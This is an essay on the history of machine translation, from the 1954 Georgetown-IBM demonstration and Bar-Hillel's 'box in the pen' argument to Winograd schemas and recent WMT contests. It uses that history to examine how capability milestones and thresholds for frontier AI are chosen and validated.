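# What the history of machine translation teaches about choosing capability milestones for AI

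## What is a capability milestone, and why study translation?

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text or speech from one human language into another. Research began in the late 1940s, almost as soon as there were computers, and people have argued about the quality of the translations ever since. These judgments have had large effects on funding. A public demonstration in 1954 attracted American government funding, and a government review in 1966 ended most of it. In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched human translators.

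Each of these episodes involved a capability milestone, a stated level of machine performance that people take as a sign of having reached something important. AI companies and governments now set such levels for frontier AI systems, the most capable in existence, and attach safety measures to each level. The long history of machine translation shows how that kind of reasoning has worked out.

### Milestones, thresholds and red lines

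The best-known milestone in translation is fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT), meaning output as good as a qualified human translator's, produced without human help. *Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins, 2001) recounts that good translation without human help already looked close to impossible at the field's first conference, in 1952. Yet in 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel still felt the need to argue against FAHQT as the goal of research.

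A capability threshold is a milestone tied in advance to a required response. In the mid-2000s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hired three teams to translate Arabic and Chinese into English under a programme called GALE. DARPA could drop the weakest team or end the programme after each yearly test. Olive (2006), the programme's manager, put existing systems at 55% accuracy on text and 35% on speech. The first-year targets were 75% for text and 65% for speech. The teams largely met them, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nothing is getting lost in translation*, and DARPA dropped no team.

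Two years on, the response to missed targets looked less strict than the word "threshold" suggests. *AGILE* (Makhoul, 2010), a report for one of the three teams, lists results against what the programme called "Go/No-Go targets". The team passed all four for Arabic but only one of four for Chinese, yet the report goes on to plan the next phase. The Chinese targets may also have been harder to reach for reasons unrelated to the software, since human translators were less accurate on Chinese too.

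In AI policy the term has a narrower sense. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The report defines capability thresholds as levels at which specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new protections, and nine of the 12 policies contain them. DARPA's contractors in GALE wanted to pass because passing kept them funded, whereas an AI developer has an incentive not to cross a threshold, because crossing it brings extra costs and perhaps a delay.

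A red line is a capability, behaviour or use that is off limits altogether. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a statement launched during the 80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, gives the example of a ban on handing nuclear launch authority to AI systems. For translation one has to invent an example, such as a rule that no court may convict on the strength of an unchecked machine translation, however well the system scores. This kind of red line restricts what people do with the system, so it requires no test of the system itself, but a red line on a capability does require a test, as does every threshold.

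### Judging a translation

Evaluators usually judge a translation on adequacy, which is how much of the source's meaning it keeps, and fluency, which is how well it reads. Suppose a Spanish notice means "The bridge will stay shut until Friday." The translation "The bridge will stay open until Friday" is fluent but badly inadequate, while "Bridge stay shut to the Friday" is just about adequate but not fluent.

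Many tests also need a reference translation, which is a human translation of the same text to compare the output with. It is only one of many acceptable answers, and it can be wrong. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined the error annotations from WMT, the yearly research conference whose contests compare translation systems on new texts. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments from 2022 to 2024 had at least one marked error.

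Post-editing means that a human corrects machine output. It began as a way to produce translations, and most people at the 1952 conference expected that machines would always need this help. DARPA's judges later used it to score GALE, counting the edits each sentence needed before its meaning was right. In its plan for the latest contest, WMT (2026) encouraged post-editing machine output to make reference translations, and announced that many language pairs would have no human reference.

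Human judgement is slow and expensive, so evaluators use proxies, which are measurable substitutes for what they care about. BLEU, an automatic score that IBM researchers published in 2002, is a proxy for translation quality. It counts the word sequences that a machine's output shares with reference translations.

Proxies can diverge from their targets in ways nobody planned for. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used newer automatic scores that need no reference translation to pick the best of up to 26 candidate translations for each of 3,277 documents. In 145 cases, the selected translation was in the wrong language. Most of these were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian.

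How far a proxy can be trusted depends on its construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. BLEU has construct validity as a measure of translation quality to the extent that better translations share more word sequences with the reference. The term "construct validity" comes from psychological testing. A construct is a quality such as intelligence or mathematical reasoning, which, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, cannot be measured directly the way height can. Evidence that a test is valid therefore has to be indirect. The test's results should agree with those of other tests of the same construct and differ from those of tests of other things.

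*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the phenomenon a test is meant to measure, the task that represents it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim people then make. In translation, the phenomenon might be translation quality, the task a few hundred news sentences, the metric BLEU, and the claim that machines now translate as well as people. A problem can arise in any one of these even if the others are sound. The paper's review of 445 language model benchmarks (standard tests) found that only 53.4% of the articles introducing them gave any evidence of construct validity.

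### Four jobs for one test

Validity also depends on the use somebody makes of a result, and a milestone can do four quite different jobs.

A capability milestone can show scientific progress, which requires only that a system beat its predecessors under the same conditions, however artificial. It can indicate understanding, meaning that the machine works from what a text means and not from surface patterns. Testing this requires examples on which surface patterns give the wrong answer. A milestone can also predict practical effects, such as whether an agency will save money or translators will lose work. The test then has to resemble the work, using real documents and including the cost of checking. Finally, a milestone can trigger an action. Someone then has to set the level beforehand and decide whether acting too early or too late is the worse mistake.

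Much of the trouble in the history of machine translation comes from using one test for several of these jobs. For example, Leon Dostert of Georgetown University had argued that the field needed a demonstration to attract funding, so the purpose of the 1954 demonstration was to trigger an action. Hutchins judges that it had little scientific value, but it stimulated large-scale research funding, as though it had been a forecast of what would soon be practical.

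The 1966 review went wrong in a different way. It compared machines with human translators on speed, accuracy and cost, which is evidence about practical effects. It recommended continued support for basic research in computational linguistics, but it also ended machine translation's standing as a leading area of science, and researchers in information retrieval lost interest in computational linguistics as a whole. BLEU has the same weakness on a smaller scale. A two-point gain may be good evidence that this month's version improves on last month's, but it doesn't show whether a hospital can hand the output to a patient.

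### Four generations of systems

What a test can reveal depends partly on how the system under test works, and that has changed three times.

In the first generation, people wrote the rules by hand. *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2014) describes the earliest programs as consisting mainly of a large bilingual dictionary and some rules for ordering the output words. More ambitious designs worked in stages. A "transfer" system analysed the source sentence into an abstract grammatical structure, converted that into a matching structure for the target language, and generated words from it. An "interlingua" system translated into a language-neutral code and then out of it. Ten languages make 90 one-way pairs, each with its own conversion rules in a transfer system, but they need only 20 converters into and out of an interlingua. In both designs the rules multiplied,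 and grammar alone could not settle which sense of an ambiguous word was right.

Around 1990 a group at IBM published results from Candide, a statistical system that replaced the rules with probabilities estimated from large collections of text paired with human translations. Given a French sentence *f*, such a system searches for the English sentence *e* that makes P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*) as large as possible. P(*f* | *e*), estimated from the paired texts, measures how well the two sentences correspond, which is roughly adequacy. P(*e*), estimated from English text alone, measures how likely the sentence is as English, which is roughly fluency. Researchers no longer had to know the languages they worked on. Hutchins counts the arrival of widely accepted metrics, including BLEU, as one reason the statistical approach dominated research after 2000.

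Neural systems, which took over in the mid-2010s, replace those separately estimated parts with a single network. Its encoder turns the source words into lists of numbers that reflect their context, and its decoder produces the translation piece by piece. At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the source and the pieces produced so far. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Training adjusts the network to make each next piece of a human translation more likely. The output reads far more smoothly than that of earlier systems, which makes errors harder to spot for anyone who cannot read the source.

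Large language models (LLMs) are also neural networks, but their developers train them on general text in many languages and then teach them to follow instructions. Translation is one of many tasks a user can request. Kanojia and colleagues tried a plain instruction, then one that asked for an analysis of the source first, one with five worked examples, and one with a description of the accompanying video or screenshot. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had a model write a series of drafts, each refining the last, and used LLMs to compare the drafts in pairs until one won. Because LLMs can follow instructions, WMT now attaches instructions about tone, terminology or file format to its test texts, and counts a failure to follow them as a translation error.

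### The record

Few other machine abilities have as long a history of public claims as translation. In the table below, the events up to 1966 are documented in Hutchins's two histories. The source for the 2025 contest is the organisers' report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025).

| Year | Milestone or test | Who acted on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
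| 1949 | Memorandum by Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation on how computers might translate | US universities, many of which began research within a few years |
| 1954 | Public demonstration by IBM and Georgetown University | US government funders; founders of new projects abroad, notably in the Soviet Union |
| 1960 | Bar-Hillel's argument that FAHQT is impossible in principle | Other researchers, with whom it carried much weight |
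| 1966 | Comparison with human translators by ALPAC, a US government advisory committee | US government sponsors; American research virtually stopped for over a decade |
| 2002 | BLEU | Researchers, and the US agencies that ran translation evaluations |
| 2016 | Google's report that its neural system had narrowed the gap with human translators | Google, which moved its public service to neural networks |
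| 2018 | Microsoft's claim of human parity (equal quality under a stated test) on Chinese–English news | Other researchers, who re-examined the comparison |
| 2025 | WMT contest: human translations in the top group for 6 of 15 language pairs | The organisers, who called for an end to easy test sets |
| 2026 | WMT contest: no human reference for 10 of 23 language pairs | Kanojia and colleagues, who built machine-made references instead |

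The tests are public and are run repeatedly. The 2025 edition of WMT was the 20th, and it covered 60 systems. Its organisers publish the source texts, the systems' output, the references and the human judgements, so outsiders can check a claim years later with methods that did not exist at the time. Kim and colleagues' count of errors in the references is one such check.

The funding decisions are also documented, which is rarer. For ALPAC and GALE, the records show what the evaluators measured, what they concluded, and what the funders then did.

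Most usefully, we know the outcomes. In 1966, ALPAC saw no prospect of useful machine translation. By 1970 the US Air Force was using a system called Systran, and in 1976 the Commission of the European Communities installed it to cope with its growing volume of documents.

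## Why was translation taken as a sign that a machine understands?

In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, the mathematician Alan Turing considered what a thinking machine could do without a body. He listed learning languages, translation, cryptography, mathematics and games such as chess. He thought learning a language would be the most impressive because it is the most human, but that it depended too much on having senses and moving about. Translation needed less contact with the outside world. Scientific American's *Translating Machines?* (1949) made a similar suggestion to a wider public, that machines able to count, calculate, play chess and even "think" might also be able to translate.

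Turing saw translation as one of several tasks on which to try out a machine. The claim that a machine must know about the world to translate well became prominent only in 1960, in an argument that machines would never do so.

### Translation as decoding

Weaver's memorandum *Translation* (1949), which started American research on machine translation, suggested that a machine might translate without understanding. It described a wartime incident in which a mathematician wrote a message of about 100 words in Turkish and encoded it as a column of five-digit numbers. The next day a colleague, who knew no Turkish and did not know what language the message was in, returned a string of letters that needed only word breaks and slight correction to become the original. Weaver guessed that the colleague had relied on the frequencies of letters and letter combinations. He then wondered whether a book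 in Chinese was simply a book in English written in a "Chinese code".

The analogy is flawed because the colleague recovered only the Turkish text, which somebody would still have had to translate into English. According to Hutchins (1999), researchers saw the fallacy very soon.

Weaver's idea about ambiguous words lasted longer. He imagined reading a book through a slit one word wide. The reader could not tell whether "fast" meant "rapid" or "motionless". If the slit widened to show N words on either side, the meaning would become clear at some value of N, and Weaver wanted to know how small N could be. *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1951) describes a RAND Corporation study in which Abraham Kaplan found that two words on each side removed almost all the ambiguity that context could remove.

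On this view, a machine might pick the right sense of a word from the words around it without anything we would call understanding. Weaver's goal was also modest. He thought "perfect" translation was almost surely unattainable, but he expected processes that would keep errors below a stated percentage.

### The box in the pen

In June 1952, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was, by his own estimate, probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation. Six years later he visited almost all the major American research centres and wrote up his conclusions in a long survey.

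Many groups were still aiming at fully automatic, high-quality translation (FAHQT). Bar-Hillel's *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) measured "high quality" against the work of "an average qualified translator". He knew that such translators make mistakes, some of which a generally poor machine would avoid, so he compared their average quality.

He considered the goal harmful because sponsors were waiting for full automation when they could already have had a machine working with a post-editor. To show that the wait was pointless, Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, used the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a small boy who looks for his toy box, finds it and is happy. He assumed that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play.

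1. Any competent reader sees at once that the box was in a playpen, so a machine as good as a qualified translator has to get this right.
2. The surrounding words do not settle it.
3. Readers settle it because they know the relative sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens.
4. To have such knowledge whenever it was needed, a machine would require a "universal encyclopedia". Nobody could supply one, because the number of facts that people know is in a sense infinite.
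5. So no "existing or imaginable program" will find the right meaning, except by some ad hoc trick that fails on the next example.

Another pair of sentences shows why neighbouring words are not enough. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain exactly the same words, but the pen is a writing tool in the first and an enclosure in the second. Any method that considers only which words occur nearby must give the same answer for both, however large N is. Bar-Hillel replied that Weaver's claim about context was true, but only for intelligent readers, who bring their knowledge with them. He accepted that neighbouring words are a powerful clue, but thought it an "80% fallacy" to expect the remaining cases to need only a little more effort.

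Bar-Hillel used chairs to illustrate how a person can know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them all. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might conceivably do the same, but said that "so far" nobody had made a serious proposal for getting one to draw such inferences when an intelligent person would.

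### Which part of the argument failed

The claim that good translation sometimes needs knowledge of the world has held up well. The tests described below show that programs without that knowledge kept making this sort of mistake for another sixty years.

The claim that machines could not have the knowledge has not held up. Bar-Hillel's evidence was that no serious proposal for giving it to them existed in 1960, yet he concluded that FAHQT was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". His point that the number of facts is infinite adds little support, because a finite set of rules can have endless consequences, as he half admits. For example, a few lines of code can produce every true statement about eight chairs. The real difficulty was getting ordinary facts about the world into the machine, and he seems to have assumed that somebody would have to write them down.

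Bar-Hillel had already named two other routes in 1951, when he wrote that to resolve ambiguities a machine would need either the relative frequencies of word sequences or a "learning" organ, which engineers could then build only in rudimentary form. Statistical systems later used the frequencies, and neural networks are learning organs. Their training text is so extensive that it contains information about the size of a toy box, even though it wasn't written to teach that. Today's large language models read "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen" as a playpen. That success is weak evidence, though, because their training text also includes decades of discussion of the sentence, including the correct reading.

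Bar-Hillel's argument also has a flaw unrelated to technology, which is that he defined quality by averages but used a single example to argue that machines could not reach it. He did not know how often such sentences occur, and was ready to admit that a whole article might contain none. A machine could get every one of them wrong and still equal the average translator by making fewer mistakes elsewhere. The pen sentence refutes the claim that a machine never fails where a human succeeds, which is a much higher standard than the one he set. His worry that readers would not notice errors in smooth output is a better reason for keeping the post-editor.

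How much a translator needs to know also depends on the text. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, Bar-Hillel (1954) wrote that translating a novel takes imagination, knowledge of the author's life and culture, and "everything that is included under experience", whereas a good translation of a scientific paper would not take the full capacities of the human brain. In the early 1970s the US Air Force paid for a study of whether fully automatic high-quality translation was a reasonable goal. After consulting 20 experts, Lehmann and Stachowitz concluded in *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* that there was apparently no absolute standard of quality, only standards for specific users and purposes. If that is right, "translation" is too broad to be a test of anything until someone specifies the texts and the readers.

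### From knowledge to understanding

Bar-Hillel's example concerned knowledge of how big things are, but other researchers made a broader claim. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued in 1968 that machine translation was impossible without a system that in some adequate sense understood the text. Wilks and Herskovits (1977) recall this argument in *An Intelligent Analyser and Generator for Natural Language*, and it led them to design their own translation system around representations of meaning and rules of inference.

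*Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) rests on a similar view, that a program has to "understand" what a conversation is about before it can handle the language sensibly. Terry Winograd, then at MIT, built a program that answered questions and obeyed commands in English about a set of toy objects. It had a detailed model of these objects and did well within its toy world, but the encyclopedia problem remained, because each new subject would have needed a new model.

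Researchers later called problems of this sort "AI-complete", meaning that solving one of them would take a machine with general human-level intelligence. Translation was a standard example. The term imitates "NP-complete" from the theory of computation. Any problem in a very large class can provably be converted into an NP-complete problem, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found a comparable way to turn a good translator into a good physicist or a good cook. Calling translation "AI-complete" was a conjecture, based on the observation that almost any piece of knowledge might be needed to translate some sentence.

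In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment, the Chinese Room, to challenge the link between performance and understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows rules about the shapes of the symbols and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. Because he still understands no Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that although the man does not understand Chinese, the whole system of man, rulebook and notes does.

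If Searle is right, no translation score, however high, could show that a machine understands. For someone choosing a milestone, the dispute matters less than it may seem, provided they say what they mean by "understands". A translation test cannot detect an inner grasp of meaning, but researchers can at least test whether a system uses a text's implications correctly in unfamiliar situations. Winograd's best-known example came to be used for this purpose.

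### Pronouns as a test of common sense

Winograd's 1970 doctoral thesis used an ambiguous pronoun to make a point about translation. In the example, city councilmen refuse to give "the women" a permit for a demonstration because "they" either feared or advocated violence. "They" means the councilmen if the verb is "feared" and the women if it is "advocated". A translator into French has to decide which is meant, because French uses "ils" for men or mixed groups and "elles" for groups of women. Winograd changed "women" to "demonstrators" in the version published in 1972. Davis (2016) observes in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* that this made the meaning clearer but lost the point about French.

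In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences. His most quoted pair is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "large". A program sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and has to pick what the pronoun refers to. Because the two sentences have opposite answers, a simple rule such as "choose the nearest noun" will be right only half the time.

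The rules excluded pairs with other clues to the answer. They ruled out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills cannot be pregnant. They also ruled out a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus "because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no program did much better than chance when the challenge was run as a contest in 2016. In 2018, systems built on BERT, Google's new language model, still did no better on a version of the test than a program that always gave the most common answer. One system reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another reached 90.1% that November. These systems had learned from large amounts of ordinary text and then from sentences like those in the test.

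The paper concluded that the test had failed, even though the people who wrote it had good reason to celebrate, as they included creators of the challenge and the graduate student behind the 72.5% result. The test was easy to score and natural for humans, but it did not adequately test commonsense reasoning. The creators had assumed that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, a machine would have to do the same.

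The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this. In a February 2011 email, he told Davis that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding untouched. Later research on the test sentences partly supports his prediction. According to the review in *WinoWhat* (2025), word statistics from large collections of text were enough to answer some of the original items. Changes that mean little to a human reader, such as a different tense or a synonym, also disrupted the models' performance.

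### The same sentences in French

Translation programs took longer to handle such pronouns than systems built for the test did. In July 2016 Davis found that Google Translate and its rivals got "they" wrong in French even when it was obvious who the word referred to. They translated "The girls sang a song and they danced" with the masculine "ils", and he could not construct any English sentence that they translated with the feminine "elles". The masculine is almost certainly more common in written text, so always using it was a reasonable policy for a program that had no better way to choose.

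Google had moved its service to neural networks by the time Hofstadter published *The Shallowness of Google Translate* in *The Atlantic* in January 2018. He gave it a passage about a couple who own two of everything: his car and her car, his towels and her towels. In French, the words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program produced the equivalent of "there is its car and its car" and lost the distinction between his and hers. A human translator would have noticed and reworded it. Hofstadter argued that the program was processing text without understanding that the words stood for anything. He did not rule out good machine translation, but he thought machines would first need ideas and experiences like ours.

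*Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (Davis 2020) reports the result for every pair tried in which the translations contained a gendered pronoun, which gives a better idea of how often the programs fail than a few chosen failures would. Davis put 37 English pairs through Google Translate and DeepL. Google got both sentences right in three pairs and DeepL in four. In nearly all the others, the program used the same pronoun twice, so it was right once and wrong once. For instance, both programs used a masculine pronoun for the trophy and for the suitcase, though "valise", the French word for suitcase, is feminine.

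The result depends heavily on the scoring method. Google gave an acceptable answer for 41 of 74 sentences, or 55%, but succeeded on only 8% of the pairs, which shows that it was mostly ignoring the word that determined the answer.

These results came two months after a research system had passed 90% on the English originals, and almost two years after Microsoft had claimed parity with human translators on news. Programs that people found useful every day, and that scored well on ordinary text, could not do what Winograd had thought translation required. Ordinary text seldom requires it, and when it does, the more common pronoun is often right by luck.

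### What current models show

The leading language models of 2026 resolve the classic pronoun sentences easily, but those sentences and their answers have been online for years, so researchers have had to look for other evidence of understanding.

Doing well on Winograd-style sentences, which are supposed to be harder, does not guarantee doing well on ordinary pronouns. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) compared systems on 11 sets of examples. Six came from existing text such as news, conversations and Wikipedia, and five were written or adapted as challenges. Meta's language model Llama 3.1, given 32 worked examples, beat a smaller specialised system called Maverick on four of the five challenge sets, but Maverick was more accurate on the ordinary pronouns.

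Some of Maverick's lead may come from training on one of the six ordinary sets, which would have taught it the annotators' conventions. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and later models may have closed the gap. But an older rule-based program generally did worse than Llama on both kinds of example, so the challenge sets did reflect a real improvement over earlier methods.

Others have written new puzzles that depend on an unstated fact. *The Model Says Walk* (2026), a paper on whether language models take account of hidden constraints, cites a February 2026 trial that asked 53 leading models whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too, though the short distance makes walking seem natural. The need to bring the car is an ordinary physical fact, like the size of a playpen.

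### Two readings of the outcome

Some people take all this to mean that machines now understand what they translate. The models have learned the facts that Bar-Hillel said a translator needs, and they use them in many other tasks too. Kocijan and colleagues offer a sensible standard for judging this. A system that has grasped that a large object will not fit in a small container should be able to use that fact to interpret the trophy sentence, follow a story about packing, plan how to load a crate and program a robot to load it. In 2022 they saw little evidence that any system reasoned so consistently. Today's models can do much more of what this standard requires.

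The other reading is that the test never required understanding. This seems right for the 2019 systems, and the test's creators agree. Extra training on similar sentences raised the systems' scores, and small changes in wording led to errors.

The old test sentences cannot show whether the models of 2026 understand language, because nearly every strong system gets them right and the answers may have been in any system's training data.

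Bar-Hillel claimed that a machine needs knowledge of the world to translate everything a qualified translator can. If he was right, a machine that could translate everything would have that knowledge. But a test can cover only a sample of sentences. A driver must be able to tell red from green to drive safely across a city, yet one who can't will still pass a test on a route where every light happens to be green. Similarly, a few hundred news sentences may contain nothing like Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen, so a good score on them is not sufficient evidence that the machine has the knowledge.

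Failure is easier to interpret than success. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organisers' own description of the test, says that a program which gets the answers wrong obviously has serious gaps in its understanding. That is fair, but a program which gets them right may still have gaps.

Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large set of short, similar questions can test common sense adequately. They suggest longer tasks, such as reading a whole document and answering questions in one's own words, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Such tests are harder to pass by a shortcut but also harder to score. Levesque had chosen questions with two possible answers because anyone could mark them.

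## What did the 1954 demonstration show?

The first public test of machine translation took place on 7 January 1954 at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English a few seconds later. The organisers had chosen the sentences beforehand and built the program to translate them.

The idea came from Leon Dostert, who had been Eisenhower's wartime interpreter. He had then set up simultaneous interpretation for the Nuremberg trials, though many people had expected it to fail. According to Ornstein (1955), in *Mechanical Translation*, Dostert had prepared a sceptical talk for the field's first conference in 1952, but destroyed the script on the way there. He came home convinced that researchers should stop speculating and try something. He persuaded IBM's chairman, a friend, to lend a computer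 and a programmer, Peter Sheridan. Paul Garvin, a linguist at Georgetown, worked out the rules. They chose Russian because Americans wanted to know what the Soviet Union was publishing and few could read the language.

In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins pieced together the test sentences from later publications and press reports and counted 61. Most are short statements about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." The rest cover other subjects, as in "A military court sentenced a sergeant to deprival of civil rights."

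### Six rules and 250 entries

The dictionary had 250 entries, each a whole Russian word, a stem or an ending. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. The first code determined which of the six rules applied to the entry, and the other two were signals for the rules of neighbouring entries.

One of the six rules swapped neighbouring words where English needed a different order. Four rules chose between two English equivalents by checking the codes of nearby entries, and one of these could also change the word order. The sixth simply printed the first equivalent.

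Journalists liked the example of the stem "ugl-", which can mean "coal" or "angle". These are the entries involved, from the dictionary that Garvin published in 1967:

| Entry | First equivalent | Second equivalent | First code | Second code | Third code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ugl- | coal | angle | 121 | none | 25 |
| -a | of | (nothing) | 131 | 222 | 25 |
| -ya | of | (nothing) | 131 | 221 | 25 |

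Suppose the text contains "vyelyichyina ugla", meaning "magnitude of angle".

1. The program finds no entry for "ugla" as a whole, so it splits the word into "ugl-" and "-a".
2. The code 121 on "ugl-" activates Rule 2, which checks the second code of whatever comes next. If that code is 221, the program takes the first equivalent, and if it is 222, the second.
3. The ending "-a" has the code 222, so the program takes "angle".
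4. The ending's own first code, 131, activates Rule 3, which looks for the code 23 on what came before. There is none, so the program takes "of" and puts it in front of the noun.

The result is "of angle". If the word is "uglya", the ending has the code 221 and the result is "of coal".

This is a reasonable way to tell the words apart, because Russian has two separate nouns with different endings in this grammatical case. But the code 222 meant only "take the second equivalent". Attached to a different ending, after the stem for "compound", the same code produced the plural "compounds". Nothing in the program marked a word as a noun, a verb or a plural.

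Before Sheridan wrote the program, the linguists tried the rules on government officials and others in Washington who knew no Russian. These people looked up the words on cards, followed the instructions and got the right translations. Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 26 years later, describes much the same exercise.

Other codes worked for particular sentences and not much else. The verb "yavlyayetsya" could be translated as "appears" or "constitutes", and the program chose between them by a code on the preceding word. Garvin gave "Vladimir" the code for "appears", and gave "law" and "understanding" the code for "constitutes". This produced acceptable sentences such as "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning" and "International understanding constitutes an important factor in decision of political questions". But if a visitor had asked for a translation of the Russian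 sentence meaning "Vladimir is an important factor", the published codes would have produced "Vladimir appears an important factor", even though Garvin's dictionary had every word needed.

The chemistry sentences left more room for variation. Using the same codes, the program could have correctly translated the Russian for "Alcohol is produced out of coal", which is not among the 61 sentences but has the same pattern as several that are. With a larger dictionary, it could have handled many more sentences of that kind.

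### What the sentences left out

Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, lists what the sample avoided, drawing on admissions by Garvin and by a later member of the Georgetown group. The sample contained no negatives, no questions, and no sentences with more than one clause. Nearly all the verbs were in the third person, the main exception being "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." An ordinary remark from a chemistry paper, such as "The reaction does not occur if the mixture is cold", falls outside these limits because it has a negative and two clauses.

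The team also avoided some difficulties that translators from Russian regularly face. Russian has no words for "the" and "a", so a translator has to decide where English needs them. Garvin used few sentences that needed them, and stored "the quality" as an alternative to "quality", so the program only had to pick one. He stored verbs whole, so the program never had to analyse their endings. The program printed either nothing for the endings of nouns and adjectives or a single preposition that Garvin had assigned in advance.

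No dictionary entry had more than two English equivalents, and the program looked only at nearby words. It could not have handled Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen," or even many sentences that need only ordinary grammar.

### What the public heard

The demonstration made the front page of the *New York Times*. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, reported that the vocabulary was only 250 words but saw "no foreseeable limits" to how many the machine could store. Dostert and Garvin told Plumb that Russian was so difficult that a system able to translate it "could handle anything".

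Dostert's best-known forecast appeared in IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954). He stressed that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. But in "five, perhaps three years", he said, electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He did not say which areas he meant or how good the translations would be.

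He also estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, as quoted in *It's all done by machine* (Ubell, 1954). That is 80 times the vocabulary of the demonstration with only about 17 times as many rules. The estimate assumes that a rule written for one set of words will usually work for others, an assumption nobody had tested.

IBM's account mixed boasting with caution. It called the result "an unqualified success" but also "a scientific sample", and repeated Dostert's description of it as a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. The comparison is too generous, because the Wrights' aeroplane flew in the same air as every later one, whereas the 701 translated sentences that its own team had picked. IBM came close to admitting this when it explained that six rules were enough for "all the words in all the sentences the 701 was asked to translate".

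Newsweek's *The Bilingual Machine* (1954) pointed out that the expensive machine was translating "selected sentences", but most of the coverage was less careful. The New York Herald Tribune's editorial *Electronic Linguistics* (1954) gave the machine an "A" in grammar and compared mass translation by machine with the invention of movable type. The linguist Mario Pei replied with a letter, *A Word on Languages* (1954), complaining about such praise for a gadget that showed promise of translating "very, very simple sentences".

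Other reports made the prepared sentences look like fresh tests. In Chemical Week's *Polyglot Brainchild* (1954), the machine translates one sentence and then dozens more "to prove that it was no accident", although the later ones came from the same prepared set. In *Noel Barber meets the Brain* (1954), from the London *Daily Mail*, Barber describes struggling to recall a few words from a stay in Russia, then handing the operator "Mi pyeryedayem mislyi posryedstvom ryechyi." This matches the first Russian sentence in IBM's press release letter for letter, in a spelling system that the Georgetown team had devised. A reader of the *Daily Mail* would have concluded that the machine could translate any sentence a visitor brought in.

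Hutchins found only 12 of the demonstration's sentences in reports of the time. Journalists preferred those on general subjects to the ones about starch and crude oil because their readers could judge them more easily. The team had also tailored the codes most closely to these general sentences, so the examples that most impressed the public were the worst guide to what the program could do with other text.

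### Was it a deception?

Many rival researchers first learned from the newspapers that Dostert was working on machine translation. They objected to announcing research this way and to showing an obviously unfinished system. They also argued that the computer must have stored the supposed translations in its memory as whole sentences.

Hutchins accepts this last charge for the general sentences and partly for the chemistry ones. The charge is wrong about how the program worked, since the published table for "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius" shows the program assembling the sentence from 13 separate entries. It is much fairer about what the test measured. Garvin had set the codes so that those entries would produce that sentence, so the result was little evidence of how the program would handle any other.

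In 1961 a group led by Ariadne Lukjanow, who had left Georgetown to start a company, presented excellent translations from *Pravda* at a conference in Teddington, near London. The presenters refused every request from the audience to try other Russian texts. Hutchins considers this later demonstration perhaps the only clear case of deception in the field's early years.

By comparison, Dostert's team behaved well. Their program ran on the computer and did what they said it did. They disclosed the size of the vocabulary and the number of rules, and handed out a worked example. It is fair to blame them for their forecasts, and for letting the general sentences suggest that the system could translate a wider range of text than it could. A year later Dostert still claimed that the experiment had produced "spontaneous, authentic, and clear translation", and had shown that people did not need to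 edit the text before or after translation. The experiment could not support either claim for Russian in general.

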